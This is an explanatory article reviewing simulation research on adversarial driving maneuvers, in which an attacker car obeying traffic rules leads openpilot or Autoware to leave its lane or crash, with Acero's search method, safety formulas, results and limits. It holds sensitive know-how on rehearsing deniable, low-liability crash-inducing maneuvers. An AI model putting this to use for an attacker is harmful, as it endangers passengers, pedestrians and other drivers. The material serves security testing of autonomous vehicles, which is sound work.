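# Driving maneuvers that endanger a targeted autonomous car without looking malicious

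## What is an adversarial driving maneuver?

An adversarial driving maneuver is a sequence of ordinary driving actions, such as braking or changing lanes, that a person chooses because it will make a nearby autonomous vehicle (AV) behave dangerously. The attacker drives a single vehicle, the attacker car, so that the AV, the victim car, leaves its lane or hits somebody else. The attacker car follows traffic rules and touches nothing, and the attacker does not break into the AV's computers. Nearly everything researchers know about these maneuvers comes from simulation.

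*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which a simulated self-driving car followed an attacker's car, keeping to the middle of its lane and adjusting its speed to the car ahead. As the two approached a bend, the attacker's car briefly hid the curve from the victim car's camera, then drove on. The victim car went straight ahead, over the sidewalk and into a concrete wall. Its software used a limited number of past camera frames. Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have seen the bend before the other car got in the way, remembered it, and taken more care while the view was blocked.

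The same kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Song and colleagues cite a 2020 video in which a passing car led a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, to steer off the road until the driver stepped in. They worry that someone could learn to cause this on purpose.

### How a car drives itself

Driving software traditionally works as a chain of modules, each using the output of the one before. First, perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, including lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians. The data are usually camera images and sometimes three-dimensional point clouds from a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Tracking then links each object from one frame to the next, which gives the software the object's speed and history. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path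 and a speed that should keep the car clear of all of them, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Authors draw the boundaries between modules differently. Song and colleagues, for instance, count tracking and prediction as parts of perception.

An attacker who only drives can influence this chain only through what the victim's sensors pick up, but an error near the start affects every later module. In the case of the bend, perception missed the curve, and the later modules, though working correctly, steered the car as if the road were straight. A maneuver can also exploit a planner that makes a bad choice even when it receives a correct picture of the scene.

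Much of the evidence concerns two open-source systems, openpilot and Autoware. Openpilot, from the company comma, runs on a small device that owners fit to an ordinary car, and it supports more than 300 models. It keeps the car centered in its lane and at a suitable distance from the car in front, while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Overview*, Autoware contains everything that autonomous driving requires, in separate modules with defined interfaces. It is built on the Robot Operating System, a common framework for connecting a robot's programs. Its modules include perception, planning, control and localization, which works out where the car is on a map.

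Researchers usually run these systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that uses the Unreal video-game engine. CARLA supplies the streets, weather, other traffic and sensor data. The driving software processes that data and sends back commands, much as it would in a real car. A simulator suits this work because nobody can responsibly search for fatal crashes on a public road.

### How much of the driving the car does

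The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering standards body SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. The scale sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the system and the human.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot continue |
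|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human |
| 2, partial driving automation | System does both | Human | Human |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, on request |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full driving automation | System, on any road a typical driver could manage | System | System |

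Under the standard, a level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in a parking lot. Features at Levels 1 to 4 work only under stated conditions, such as on certain roads or in certain weather. Song and colleagues describe a Level 3 car as one that needs an alert driver at all times, but under the standard the person need not supervise and must only be ready to respond when the system signals for help. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment.

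SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous" because people use it for everything from driver assistance to full automation. Security researchers use it this broadly. Song and colleagues tested openpilot as a Level 2 system and Autoware as a Level 4 one, and other researchers have attacked plain adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed or a set gap to the car in front and is only Level 1 by itself.

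How alarming a result should be depends partly on the car's level of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, a human is still officially driving, and a driver who was watching the road might have saved the car at the bend, but the simulation did not model one. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention. At Level 4, the people inside are passengers, and the software has to handle the situation without their help.

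### What the attacker knows and wants

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of the attacker's abilities, knowledge and goal. In Song and colleagues' model, the attacker controls one car near the victim car and knows which driving software the victim car runs. They can also use their car's cameras or lidar to measure the victim car's speed and relative position. They look for a suitable maneuver in a simulator beforehand, then program it into their car or drive it by hand. Their goal is to make the victim car hit a fixed object or a nearby road user other than the attacker.

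An attacker can easily get to know openpilot by installing the same version at home. A manufacturer's closed system would be much harder to rehearse against, and the published attacks provide little evidence about that case.

The attacker in this model also wants to avoid injury and blame. Song and colleagues call a maneuver low liability when the attacker car breaks none of a stated set of traffic rules. They chose rules that apply nearly everywhere, about obeying signals and speed limits and driving on the correct side of the road, and wrote them into the search as formal constraints, along with a ban on hitting anything. "Low liability" therefore means only that the attacker car meets these constraints, and a court that had seen the attacker's simulator files might well find the attacker liable.

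*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser model. The attacker also controls one car and must avoid a crash, but the definition includes no traffic laws, only a preference for smooth driving that will not attract suspicion. A maneuver that counts as an attack in one paper might therefore not count as one in another.

These maneuvers leave less evidence than most earlier attacks on AVs. Other researchers have misled driving software by altering traffic signs, projecting images into the scene, or feeding false signals to the sensors. These methods can work, but an investigator may later find the altered sign or the transmitter. Investigators could also find evidence of two attacks that come closer to ordinary driving. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a vehicle's altered appearance makes an AV misjudge where that vehicle is heading. In one example, the AV's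 software placed the other vehicle increasingly far to the left of its true position, eventually by more than a meter, and the AV gave up a safe overtaking maneuver. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, an attacker car with a display on its rear that draws a following AV away from its route. JackZebra stops at red lights and switches the display off while it waits. To passengers and bystanders, the attacker and the AV both appear to be driving normally, but a police officer who pulled the attacker over would find the screen.

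If an attack uses only a maneuver, any evidence is in the driving itself and in what the attacker did beforehand, because there is no screen to find.

### Accidents and opponents

Developers often call the difficult traffic they test their cars against "adversarial", which can cause confusion. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes reactive traffic, which responds to the AV much as human drivers would, from adversarial traffic, which produces realistic but dangerous encounters. Both are used for safety testing, in which engineers make the simulated traffic difficult to find out sooner what may go wrong by chance.

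Security testing examines what an attacker can cause deliberately, and this changes which crashes are of interest. A safety engineer may learn something from a crash in which a simulated car cuts in too sharply and the AV hits it. Song and colleagues discard such cases because an attacker who gets hit is no longer safe or blameless. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues likewise set two goals that the search must meet together: other cars crash, and the attacker's car does not.

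An engineer with limited time can reasonably put off fixing a failure that requires an unlikely combination of positions and speeds. Rarity is also a weaker reason for delay when an attacker could cause the failure, because the attacker can wait until most of those conditions arise and then create the rest.

It is unclear how much of this testing the industry does. In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, the final report of a project under a US Department of Transportation research program, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) write that developers run numerous simulated tests but, as far as the researchers know, do not test for malicious physical interactions, such as hostile driving or people placing traffic cones on an AV's hood. Because this is an outside view and companies need not publish their test plans, it may well miss private work.

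### Why an AV is a different kind of victim

A malicious driver can also make human drivers crash, and doesn't need a simulator to do it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues see two differences when the target is an autonomous car. One is that the attack is easier to repeat. People drive differently from one another and from day to day, so a maneuver that works on one driver may not work on the next. Cars that run the same software with the same sensors and settings should respond to the same situation in much the same way, so a maneuver that works on one may work on all of them. Celik and colleagues worry that people could share such a maneuver and repeat it around the world.

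The other difference is the attacker's own risk. Someone who brakes in front of a human driver may well get rear-ended. An attacker targeting an AV can practice on a copy of its software and learn in advance that the car will miss them. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues did not compare AVs with human drivers, so this claim is plausible but untested.

All of this depends on how alike the copies are, and the evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues found 219 successful attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, but no single trajectory that crashed both. In one Autoware case, they changed a single setting from its default value and replayed the identical attack, and the victim car stopped in time. Small errors by the attacker also mattered. When Song and colleagues added random deviations of up to 5% to the attacker car's commands, the attacks worked only about a quarter of the time. This is far from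 something anybody could copy from a video, but a patient attacker who loses nothing by failing might accept one success in four.

The software an attacker has studied can also change. Song and colleagues tested openpilot 0.8.6. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma's 2026 release announcement, the company has since replaced the hand-written planning method with a neural network and trained the driving model entirely inside a learned simulator. The new model still works from a short window of recent frames, so it may still have the weakness at the bend, but a test of the old version can't show whether it does. The Autoware documentation now also lists support for end-to-end models, in which one network does much of the processing from sensor data to driving plan. Uniform software also helps the defender, because a developer who fixes a flaw can send one fix to every car.

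### From false taillights to hostile driving

Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, modeled how one malicious intervention could spread into a pile-up, but the adversary tampered with cars' electronics, delaying taillights or falsifying speedometers, and the victims were mostly human drivers. By 2022 Salgado, Cardenas and colleagues were searching for attacks on collision-avoidance systems in which the attacker only braked. In 2023 Song and colleagues searched over steering, throttle and brake together, targeted complete driving systems, and required the attacker to obey traffic rules. Cardenas's group followed in 2024 with D4, whose attacker could accelerate as well as brake but had to follow a fixed pattern, and in 2025 with D4+, which searches for the pattern instead of fixing it in advance. During 2024 the two groups also worked together on the project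 that Celik and colleagues report, using generative flow networks, a machine-learning method that looks for many different solutions instead of a single best one. Celik and colleagues described the research in 2025 as "still in its early stages". The 2026 work on camouflage and rear displays again uses special equipment, but on cars that otherwise drive normally.

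## How are danger and innocence defined so that a computer can check them?

To find adversarial maneuvers, Song and colleagues built a search tool called Acero and ran 7,000 simulated test cases with it. Watching every drive was impractical, so the program had to check whether the victim car was in danger and whether the attacker car was driving acceptably. The researchers therefore had to define phrases such as "stays in its lane" and "looks innocent" as conditions on positions, speeds and pedal commands. These conditions determine what counts as an attack, and some are open to dispute.

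### "Always" and "eventually"

Whether a car is in its lane can change from one moment to the next, so researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They mainly use two operators. "Always", written as G (for "globally") or a small box, requires a condition to hold at every moment of a drive. "Eventually", written as F (for "finally"), requires it to hold at least once. A car breaks the rule "always, the car is inside its lane" as soon as it crosses the line, whatever it does afterwards, but it breaks the rule "eventually, the car stops" only if the drive ends without a stop.

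Celik and colleagues combine "always" and "eventually" in a rule for crosswalks: always, if a pedestrian is crossing, then eventually the car stops before the crosswalk. This rule has no deadline, so a car that drove straight through while somebody was crossing and stopped at the same crosswalk an hour later would satisfy it. Metric temporal logic, which Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues use, attaches a time interval to each operator, so a rule can require a stop within, say, three seconds. Signal temporal logic also has time intervals and works directly on measured quantities such as speed and distance. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose it for both reasons in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

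Mistakes in such formulas can be hard to spot. Celik and colleagues' other example is supposed to make a car keep to its lane unless it deliberately changes lanes. As printed, though, one part of the formula is automatically true whenever no lane change is starting, which makes the whole formula true. A car that drifted off the road would satisfy it. They offer the formula only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that complex rules were hard to express in temporal logic. They used large language models to summarize the rules from NHTSA standards and state driving regulations.

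### Measuring how close a drive came to danger

The robustness value of a drive is positive when the drive satisfies a formula and negative when the drive breaks it, and its size shows by how much. This helps a search program more than a yes-or-no verdict would. If 200 attempts all leave the victim car safely in its lane, the program can use their robustness values to find which came closest to pushing it out.

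For a simple condition, such as "distance greater than 2 m", the value is the measured quantity minus the limit. "Always" takes the smallest value during the drive, because a single violation breaks it, and "eventually" takes the largest, because meeting the condition once satisfies it. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a car must always stay inside its lane, and at four moments it is 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 m from the edge. The robustness value is the smallest of these, 0.1, so the car has narrowly kept to its lane. If the third reading were −0.2, meaning 20 cm over the line, the value would be −0.2. Now suppose the car must eventually drop below 1 m/s, and its speed falls from 9 to 4 to 0.4 m/s. Subtracting each speed from 1 gives −8, −3 and 0.6. The robustness value is the largest of these, 0.6, so the car has satisfied the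 formula.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues treat a value of exactly zero as undecided, while Zeng and colleagues count it as a pass. Some values are in meters and others in seconds, which makes them hard to compare within one formula, so Zeng and colleagues divide each value by a typical size for that quantity. Song and colleagues test one requirement at a time, partly because two requirements might call for conflicting maneuvers from the attacker car.

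### Acero's seven safety requirements

Song and colleagues based their seven safety requirements, which they call missions, on what they describe as NHTSA standards, but they cite only the agency's general web page on automated vehicles. Two of the researchers spent a total of two and a half hours identifying the requirements and writing them as formulas. The requirements are a sensible list of what an AV should be able to handle, but they have no legal force.

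| Safety requirement | Automation level | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 2 | Distance to the area outside the lane |
| Keep out of restricted areas, such as sidewalks | 3 and 4 | Distance to the nearest restricted area |
| Follow the car in front | 2 | TTC minus reaction time and stopping time |
| Respond to static obstacles | 3 and 4 | TTC minus stopping time |
| Respond to vehicles changing lanes or cutting in | 3 and 4 | TTC minus stopping time |
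| Respond to oncoming vehicles that encroach | 3 and 4 | TTC minus stopping time |
| Respond to cyclists, pedestrians, animals and other moving objects | 3 and 4 | TTC minus stopping time |

All seven begin with "always". For the first two, Acero finds the forbidden point nearest to the victim car and calculates the straight-line distance to it:

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Here (x₁, y₁) is the victim car's position and (x₂, y₂) is the forbidden point. This distance can't be negative, so Song and colleagues count zero as a violation. By this measure, a car that has just crossed the line scores the same as one that has gone into a ditch.

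The other five requirements use time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present velocity. When one car is catching up with another, the calculation is simple:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*, a test protocol from Europe's new-car safety rating program, defines TTC in essentially the same way. Acero subtracts a threshold from the TTC to get the robustness value. For most of these requirements, the threshold is the time the victim car needs to brake to a stop. For car-following, Song and colleagues add a human reaction time, presumably because this is a Level 2 function and a person is still in charge. They took reaction times from earlier research and stopping times from the car's official braking data.

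The safety margin that the threshold provides depends on the obstacle. A car that brakes steadily for a parked truck averages half its original speed while it slows down, so it covers half the distance it would have covered without braking. A threshold equal to the full stopping time therefore leaves twice the distance the car needs to stop. That threshold does not guarantee safety from an oncoming car, which can still hit the victim car after it has stopped.

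### Why a violation need not mean a crash

Suppose the victim car is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 30 m behind a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s. The gap is closing at 10 m/s, so TTC is 3 s. Assume a reaction time of 1 s and full braking at 8 m/s². Stopping from 25 m/s would take 25 ÷ 8, or about 3.1 s, and adding the reaction time gives a threshold of about 4.1 s. The robustness value is therefore about −1.1, which Acero would record as a violation.

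Yet the victim car has plenty of room. It only needs to slow to 15 m/s, not stop. The gap shrinks by 10 m during the reaction time and by another 10² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 6 m, while the car brakes at its full 8 m/s², for a total of about 16 m of the 30 m available. Gentler braking, at slightly more than 2.5 m/s², would also be enough, because 20 m remain after the reaction time. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, a collision risk is "imminent" only if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the crash.

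TTC can also miss danger. If the victim car is driving at 25 m/s, 5 m behind another car at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so the formula predicts no collision. But if the front car braked hard, the victim car would travel 25 m before it began to slow down. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal set of driving rules that also assigns blame for a collision, handles this case better because it requires enough distance to cope if the car ahead brakes suddenly.

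The strict threshold does not seem to have inflated Song and colleagues' crash figures. Every TTC violation they counted came with a collision, and all the violations without a collision were lane departures. But their figures don't show whether a better driver could have avoided those collisions.

### Could a careful driver have avoided it?

The United Nations regulation on active lane-keeping systems requires that they not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It provides two models of human driving to determine which collisions are preventable in three types of highway event, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains.

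Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They take a simulated crash, keep the other car's movements exactly as they were, and replace the AV with a model of a careful and competent driver. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the crash to the AV. The share of crashes attributed to the AV depended on the program that generated them, ranging from 7.3% for an older program called STRIVE to 88.7% for CARS, which Xiao and colleagues designed to generate such crashes. Many simulated crashes therefore reveal little about the AV, because the model driver would have crashed too.

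The result also depends on the model. Of the CARS crashes, 88.7% passed with the main model, 79.7% and 97.1% passed with two others, and only 73.8% passed with all three. Xiao and colleagues use models that only brake, so the results are less reliable for conflicts that involve steering or crossing paths. Song and colleagues did not run a test like this on Acero's crashes, so their argument that a human would have coped at the bend is plausible but untested.

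Zeng and colleagues count a scenario as useful only if the victim car can avoid the attack. The victim car must carry on as if nothing had happened until a short reaction time after the attack becomes visible. In a scenario where the car ahead brakes, the attack becomes visible once that car has slowed at more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 s, and the reaction time is 0.6 s. The attack is avoidable if a program can then find a path for the victim car that stays on the road and doesn't hit anyone. The program uses the attacker car's future movements, which no real driver knows, so they also try a fixed braking response that doesn't use this information.

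Acero's seven formulas don't refer to the attacker car, so they can't establish that it caused a violation. This matters for pedestrians and cyclists because Song and colleagues found that Autoware sometimes failed to detect small moving objects regardless of what the attacker car did. A search that ignored the victim car's robustness value found about as many of these failures as Acero did. In a different case, they tested whether the attacker car was the cause by removing it, and the victim car then stopped safely. Zeng and colleagues automate part of this check by rejecting any description of an attack that is already true of the original drive.

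### Rules for the attacker car

Acero also applies seven constraints to the attacker car. Some protect the attacker from a crash, and others stand in for innocence.

| The attacker car must always | How Acero expresses it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Obey traffic signals and signs, including speed limits | No violation | Innocence |
| Drive on the correct side of the road | Direction of travel matches the road's | Innocence |
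| Use only one pedal at a time | Throttle and brake never on together | Safety |
| Avoid excessive commands | Throttle, brake and steering each below 60% of the maximum | Safety and innocence |
| Avoid hitting anything | TTC above zero | Safety and innocence |
| Keep a safe distance when following | TTC above the threshold | Safety |
| Keep a safe distance when changing lanes | TTC above the threshold | Safety |

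Song and colleagues chose the two traffic laws partly because breaking them causes many real accidents. They banned the use of both pedals because it could make the attacker lose control. They set the 60% limit partly to exclude brake-checking, in which a driver brakes sharply to startle or punish the person behind.

Acero can enforce some of these constraints by restricting the commands it tries. It never selects one above the 60% limit, and it uses a single number for both pedals, positive for throttle and negative for brake. For the speed limit, it stops adding throttle once the car is going too fast, which, taken literally, allows the car to exceed the limit briefly. To enforce the crash and safe-distance constraints, Acero has to try a command in the simulator and discard it if the attacker car breaks one of them.

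Acero users can add local traffic laws or switch constraints off. Switching constraints off may uncover more attacks, but those attacks may hurt or expose the attacker.

### The attacker's two goals in D4

In the D4 line of work, the attacker drives at the head of a row of cars that use ACC. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a formula with two parts:

- Eventually, the distance between two neighboring cars behind the attacker is no longer greater than a set safety distance.
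- Always, the distance between the attacker car and the car directly behind it is greater than that safety distance.

Both parts of the formula must be true. The formula describes the attacker's success, not the victim's safety, so the search looks for a robustness value above zero, whereas Acero tries to lower the value. Suppose the safety distance is 5 m. If two of the following cars come within 4.5 m of each other, the first part has a value of 0.5. If the car behind the attacker never comes closer than 8 m, the second part has a value of 3. The formula takes the smaller value, 0.5, which is above zero, so the attack succeeds. If that car had come within 4 m of the attacker, the second part would have been −1 and the attack would have failed, no matter how badly the others had crashed.

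Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues describe the first part as a crash, but the formula only compares a distance with a limit. They measure between the centers of adjacent cars, so a limit of about one car length would correspond to contact. With that limit, the second part guarantees only that nobody touches the attacker. A larger limit would keep the attacker safer, but the first part would then count near misses as crashes. Separate limits for the two parts would avoid this tradeoff.

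### How innocent is a low-liability maneuver?

Acero's definition of low liability is useful because a computer can check it, other researchers can apply it to their own maneuvers, and it excludes crude attacks such as ramming the victim car. It is also stricter than D4+, which allows full throttle and full braking. Many successful D4+ maneuvers used both, and Acero would have rejected those commands.

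But a driver can obey Acero's rules and still drive badly enough to break the law. Many countries have offenses such as careless or reckless driving, for which a court considers the driving as a whole and asks whether a competent person would have driven that way. Acero has no equivalent. It also omits some ordinary rules. For example, it doesn't check whether the attacker car signaled before changing lanes, because the car's commands consist only of throttle, brake and steering.

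The limit on pedals and steering is a rough substitute for judgment because it applies to how far the driver presses the pedal rather than how quickly the car slows. If a car can brake at 8 m/s² and its braking force rises evenly with the pedal, which is a simplification, a command just under 60% would give almost 4.8 m/s². Zeng and colleagues class anything above 3.5 m/s² as hard braking. The steering limit is even less restrictive at highway speed. Turning the wheel to 60% of its range would demand a far tighter bend than the tires could hold, so an attacker could swerve violently while staying well within the limit.

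The safe-distance constraints have the same weakness as TTC. An attacker car that matches the victim car's speed, or is pulling away from it, can drive very close to it without reducing TTC. From Song and colleagues' driving logs, it appears that attacks often involved driving close. The researchers report that attacks worked better in good weather because the attacker car could pass near obstacles and the victim car more precisely without hitting them.

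Song and colleagues write that their maneuvers look innocent to an outside observer, but some of their descriptions suggest otherwise. They describe an attacker car "driving erratically", its "abrupt movements", a fake attempt to cut in and a "hard brake" by a vehicle in front. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a test in which people watched the maneuvers and judged them, so we don't know whether a police officer or a driving instructor would find many of them unremarkable.

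*Beyond Crash*, the work on the attacker car with a rear display, does compare the victim car's behavior under attack with its normal driving. On the same route with and without the attack, it measured how smoothly the victim car drove and how many traffic rules it broke. The results were mostly similar, although the attack led to two stop-sign violations and the normal runs had none. Researchers could compare Acero's attacker car, rather than the victim, with ordinary drivers in much the same way.

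However, an attacker may not need to look innocent. Song and colleagues describe the driver in the 2020 Tesla video as possibly "aggressive" or "inconsiderate" but not as obviously malicious. Looking careless may be enough for an attacker who would accept a fine for a lane change to avoid a charge of deliberately causing a crash.

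## What did tests on openpilot and Autoware find?

Song and colleagues ran Acero 2,000 times against openpilot and 5,000 times against Autoware in CARLA. In 341 of the 7,000 runs, or 4.87%, the attacker car made the victim car break a safety requirement while keeping to its own constraints. That rate depends partly on how the program looked for attacks, because a better search would have found more of them.

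### Building an attack one command at a time

Each run starts with a road, some weather, any other road users, and the two cars at random positions and speeds. Acero then builds the attacker's drive from short commands that each set the steering and either the throttle or the brake. To choose a command, it works out the area the attacker car could reach next and divides it into a grid. It picks a random point in each cell and calculates the command that would take the car there.

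Acero tries these candidate commands one by one in the simulator. It discards any command that makes the attacker car break a constraint. For each of the others, it records the victim car's new robustness value and then restores the scene. It keeps the command that gave the lowest value. If several commands tie, it picks the one that leaves the attacker car closest to the victim car, where the attacker has more influence over what happens next.

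Suppose the victim car's robustness value is 2.0 and Acero tries four commands. One lowers the value to 0.9 but makes the attacker car hit a cyclist, so Acero discards it. The others give 2.1, 1.9 and 1.6. Acero keeps the command that gives 1.6 and repeats the process from there.

After the first command, Acero narrows the search. It calculates how the attacker car has just moved relative to the victim car:

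guidance vector = (a₂ − v₂) − (a₁ − v₁)

Here a₁ and v₁ are the positions of the attacker car and the victim car before the command, and a₂ and v₂ are their positions after it. Acero then tries only the cells in the direction of this vector. For instance, if moving forward and to the left of the victim car lowered the robustness value, the next cells it tries are also forward and to the left. The run succeeds when the value reaches zero. If it doesn't reach zero after a set number of commands, Acero starts again with new positions and speeds.

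This kind of search, called hill climbing, is simple and needs no training data. But it always takes the best immediate step, so it can miss a maneuver that has to make the victim car safer for a moment before endangering it. Even when a run ended without a violation, a successful attack may therefore have been possible from the same starting point.

### Why the driving software has to restart

Two commands can be compared fairly only if both start from the same situation. A simulator can easily put the cars back where they were, but the tested version of openpilot also had a memory, because it fed its video frames into a recurrent neural network, which carries information over from earlier frames. After Acero tried one command and the cars were reset, the network would still hold information from the driving that had been undone. The other vehicles would then appear to jump from one place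 to another, and Acero might record a failure that the jump had caused.

To avoid this, Acero returns to the beginning of the scene, clears the old frames from the driving software's memory and replays every command chosen so far before trying the next candidate. With nine candidates at each of ten steps, a program that could go back one step would execute 90 trial commands. Replaying everything takes one command per candidate at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of 9 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 495.

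On average, a complete run took 251 seconds for openpilot and 542 seconds for Autoware, which needed more than five minutes just to start. At that rate, all 7,000 runs would take about 890 hours of computing, or 12 days on the three desktop computers that Song and colleagues used, so an attacker would not need a laboratory's budget. That is about one successful attack for every 40 minutes of computing on openpilot and one for every six hours on Autoware.

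Adapting Acero from openpilot to Autoware took two of the researchers about 20 hours. They also wanted to test Apollo, Baidu's driving system, but its usual simulator couldn't accept new commands for the attacker car during a run. An unofficial link to CARLA moved Apollo's car by teleporting it from point to point, which would have made the results meaningless.

### Fourteen scenes

Song and colleagues tested openpilot on the two Level 2 requirements and Autoware on the other five. For each requirement, they did 500 runs in simple scenes and 500 in busy ones. The simple scenes had default weather and only the road users needed for the requirement. In the busy scenes, they added a road sign, a pedestrian, a cyclist and another vehicle, and drew the weather at random from distributions based on real data.

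The attacker car could be any of 27 sedan, SUV or truck models. The victim car was always a Tesla Model 3 for openpilot and a Toyota Prius for Autoware, because each system's simulator version had that car's physical properties built in. Openpilot drove with cameras alone, although on a real car it may also use radar. Autoware had cameras, lidar and radar. Neither victim car had automatic emergency braking.

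| Safety requirement | System | Road | Violations, simple scene (of 500) | Violations, busy scene (of 500) | Clusters of similar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | openpilot | Roundabout | 63 | 38 | 5 |
| Follow the car in front | openpilot | Highway | 40 | 78 | 8 |
| Keep out of restricted areas | Autoware | Roundabout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to static obstacles | Autoware | Intersection | 8 | 6 | 3 |
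| Respond to lane changes and cut-ins | Autoware | Highway | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles | Autoware | Intersection | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and other moving objects | Autoware | Intersection | 17 | 12 | 3 |

The victim car hit something in 250 of the 341 violations. Song and colleagues report that 57.8% of all violations ended in a collision with another vehicle, 8.5% with a pedestrian or cyclist, and 7% with a static object such as a road sign. Their detailed counts instead list six of the static-object collisions as collisions with vehicles. All six come from the tests with static obstacles, which could be stopped vehicles, so either label is reasonable.

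Only 10 of openpilot's 101 violations led to a collision, and the other 91 were lane departures. This is partly because the simple scene had no other traffic for the car to hit, but even in the busy scene only 4 of 38 violations led to a collision. Drifting out of a lane in a roundabout is dangerous, but these results are less serious than the 118 highway collisions in the car-following tests.

### Is openpilot easier to attack than Autoware?

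Acero succeeded in about 11% of its runs against openpilot (219 of 2,000) and 2.4% of its runs against Autoware (122 of 5,000). These rates can't be used to rank the two systems, because the tests and the sensors were different. Only Autoware's tests included a pedestrian at an intersection, and only openpilot's included following a car under the stricter threshold that includes a human reaction time.

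A slightly fairer comparison narrows the gap. Counting only collisions lowers openpilot's rate to 6.4%, and leaving out the restricted-area requirement, which Autoware never broke, raises Autoware's to about 3.1%. The choice of tests could easily explain the remaining difference of roughly two to one, since Autoware's own rate ranged from zero to 8.4% depending on the requirement and the scene. Ranking the systems would require testing both in the same scenes.

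The rates also don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed on a road. Acero randomized the starting positions and speeds, and many of them gave the attacker car little chance. In the simple cut-in scene, most successful attacks began within a fairly narrow range of distances and with the two cars at similar speeds. If the cars started too close together, the attacker car tended to crash, and if they started too far apart, it had no effect on the victim car. A real attacker could wait for a good starting position but would have to cope with traffic that the tests didn't simulate.

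Autoware never entered a restricted area in 1,000 runs because, according to Song and colleagues, it planned its route before setting off and didn't change it unless it received a new destination. The attacker car could make Autoware brake or fail to brake, but couldn't draw it onto a sidewalk or into a one-way street. With no violations in that many runs, the success rate of this search is probably below 0.3%. That estimate applies to one roundabout and a planner that rarely left its route, so it might not carry over to software that plans more freely.

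### Traffic and the attacker's vehicle

Overall, Acero found slightly fewer violations in the busy scenes, 162 compared with 179. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra vehicles left the attacker car less room to maneuver within its constraints. That explanation fits the cut-in tests, where violations fell from 42 to 15, but not the car-following tests, where they almost doubled from 40 to 78. The weather changed along with the traffic, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

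Trucks, which hide more of the road than smaller vehicles, made most of the successful attacks in simple scenes but not in busy ones. They made 33 of the 40 in the simple car-following scene and all 17 in the simple scene with pedestrians and cyclists. In the busy versions of those scenes, SUVs made 46 of the 78 car-following attacks, and sedans made 8 of the 12 attacks involving pedestrians and other moving objects. Across the whole study, trucks made 129 successful attacks, SUVs 120 and sedans 92. Song and colleagues don't report how often each type took part, so the trucks' higher total may only reflect how many of the 27 models were trucks.

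### How many different attacks are there?

Many of the 341 attacks were nearly identical. To fix the underlying problems, a developer needs to know how many distinct maneuvers there are, so Acero groups the attacks by how similar the attackers' paths are.

Acero first expresses each path relative to the victim car's starting position. If one path is longer, Acero slides the shorter one along it to find the best match, scored by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Acero groups two attacks into the same cluster if the difference between their paths is below a chosen threshold.

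The attacks fell into 13 clusters for openpilot and 15 for Autoware. The total of 28 is a useful rough measure of variety, but Song and colleagues overstate it by calling these "unique" attacks. They set a different clustering threshold for each requirement, because cars cover more ground on a highway than on a city street. Looser thresholds would have produced fewer clusters. They also seem to have grouped the attacks from the simple and busy scenes separately and added the results, so a maneuver that worked in both could count twice. The published algorithm adds up positive and negative differences between two paths, which can cancel out and make different paths look similar, though the code the researchers ran may handle this differently.

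### Do the attacks work a second time?

To test whether the attacks depended on the exact conditions in which the program found them, Song and colleagues picked one attack at random from each cluster and replayed its commands under CARLA's 14 preset weather conditions, from a clear noon to heavy rain at sunset. The openpilot attacks succeeded in 36.8% of these trials and the Autoware attacks in 22.9%.

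Individual attacks varied widely around these averages. The most reliable openpilot attack worked in 10 of the 14 conditions and the least reliable in one. Four of the Autoware attacks didn't work in any condition, and three of those were cut-ins. The only other cut-in tested worked in two conditions. Cut-ins made up 57 of Autoware's 122 violations, so almost half of the total comes from a type of attack that was very hard to repeat in different weather.

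The attacks succeeded less often in rain (21.4%) than in dry conditions (29.1%), because bad weather also makes it harder for the attacker car to drive close to others without hitting them.

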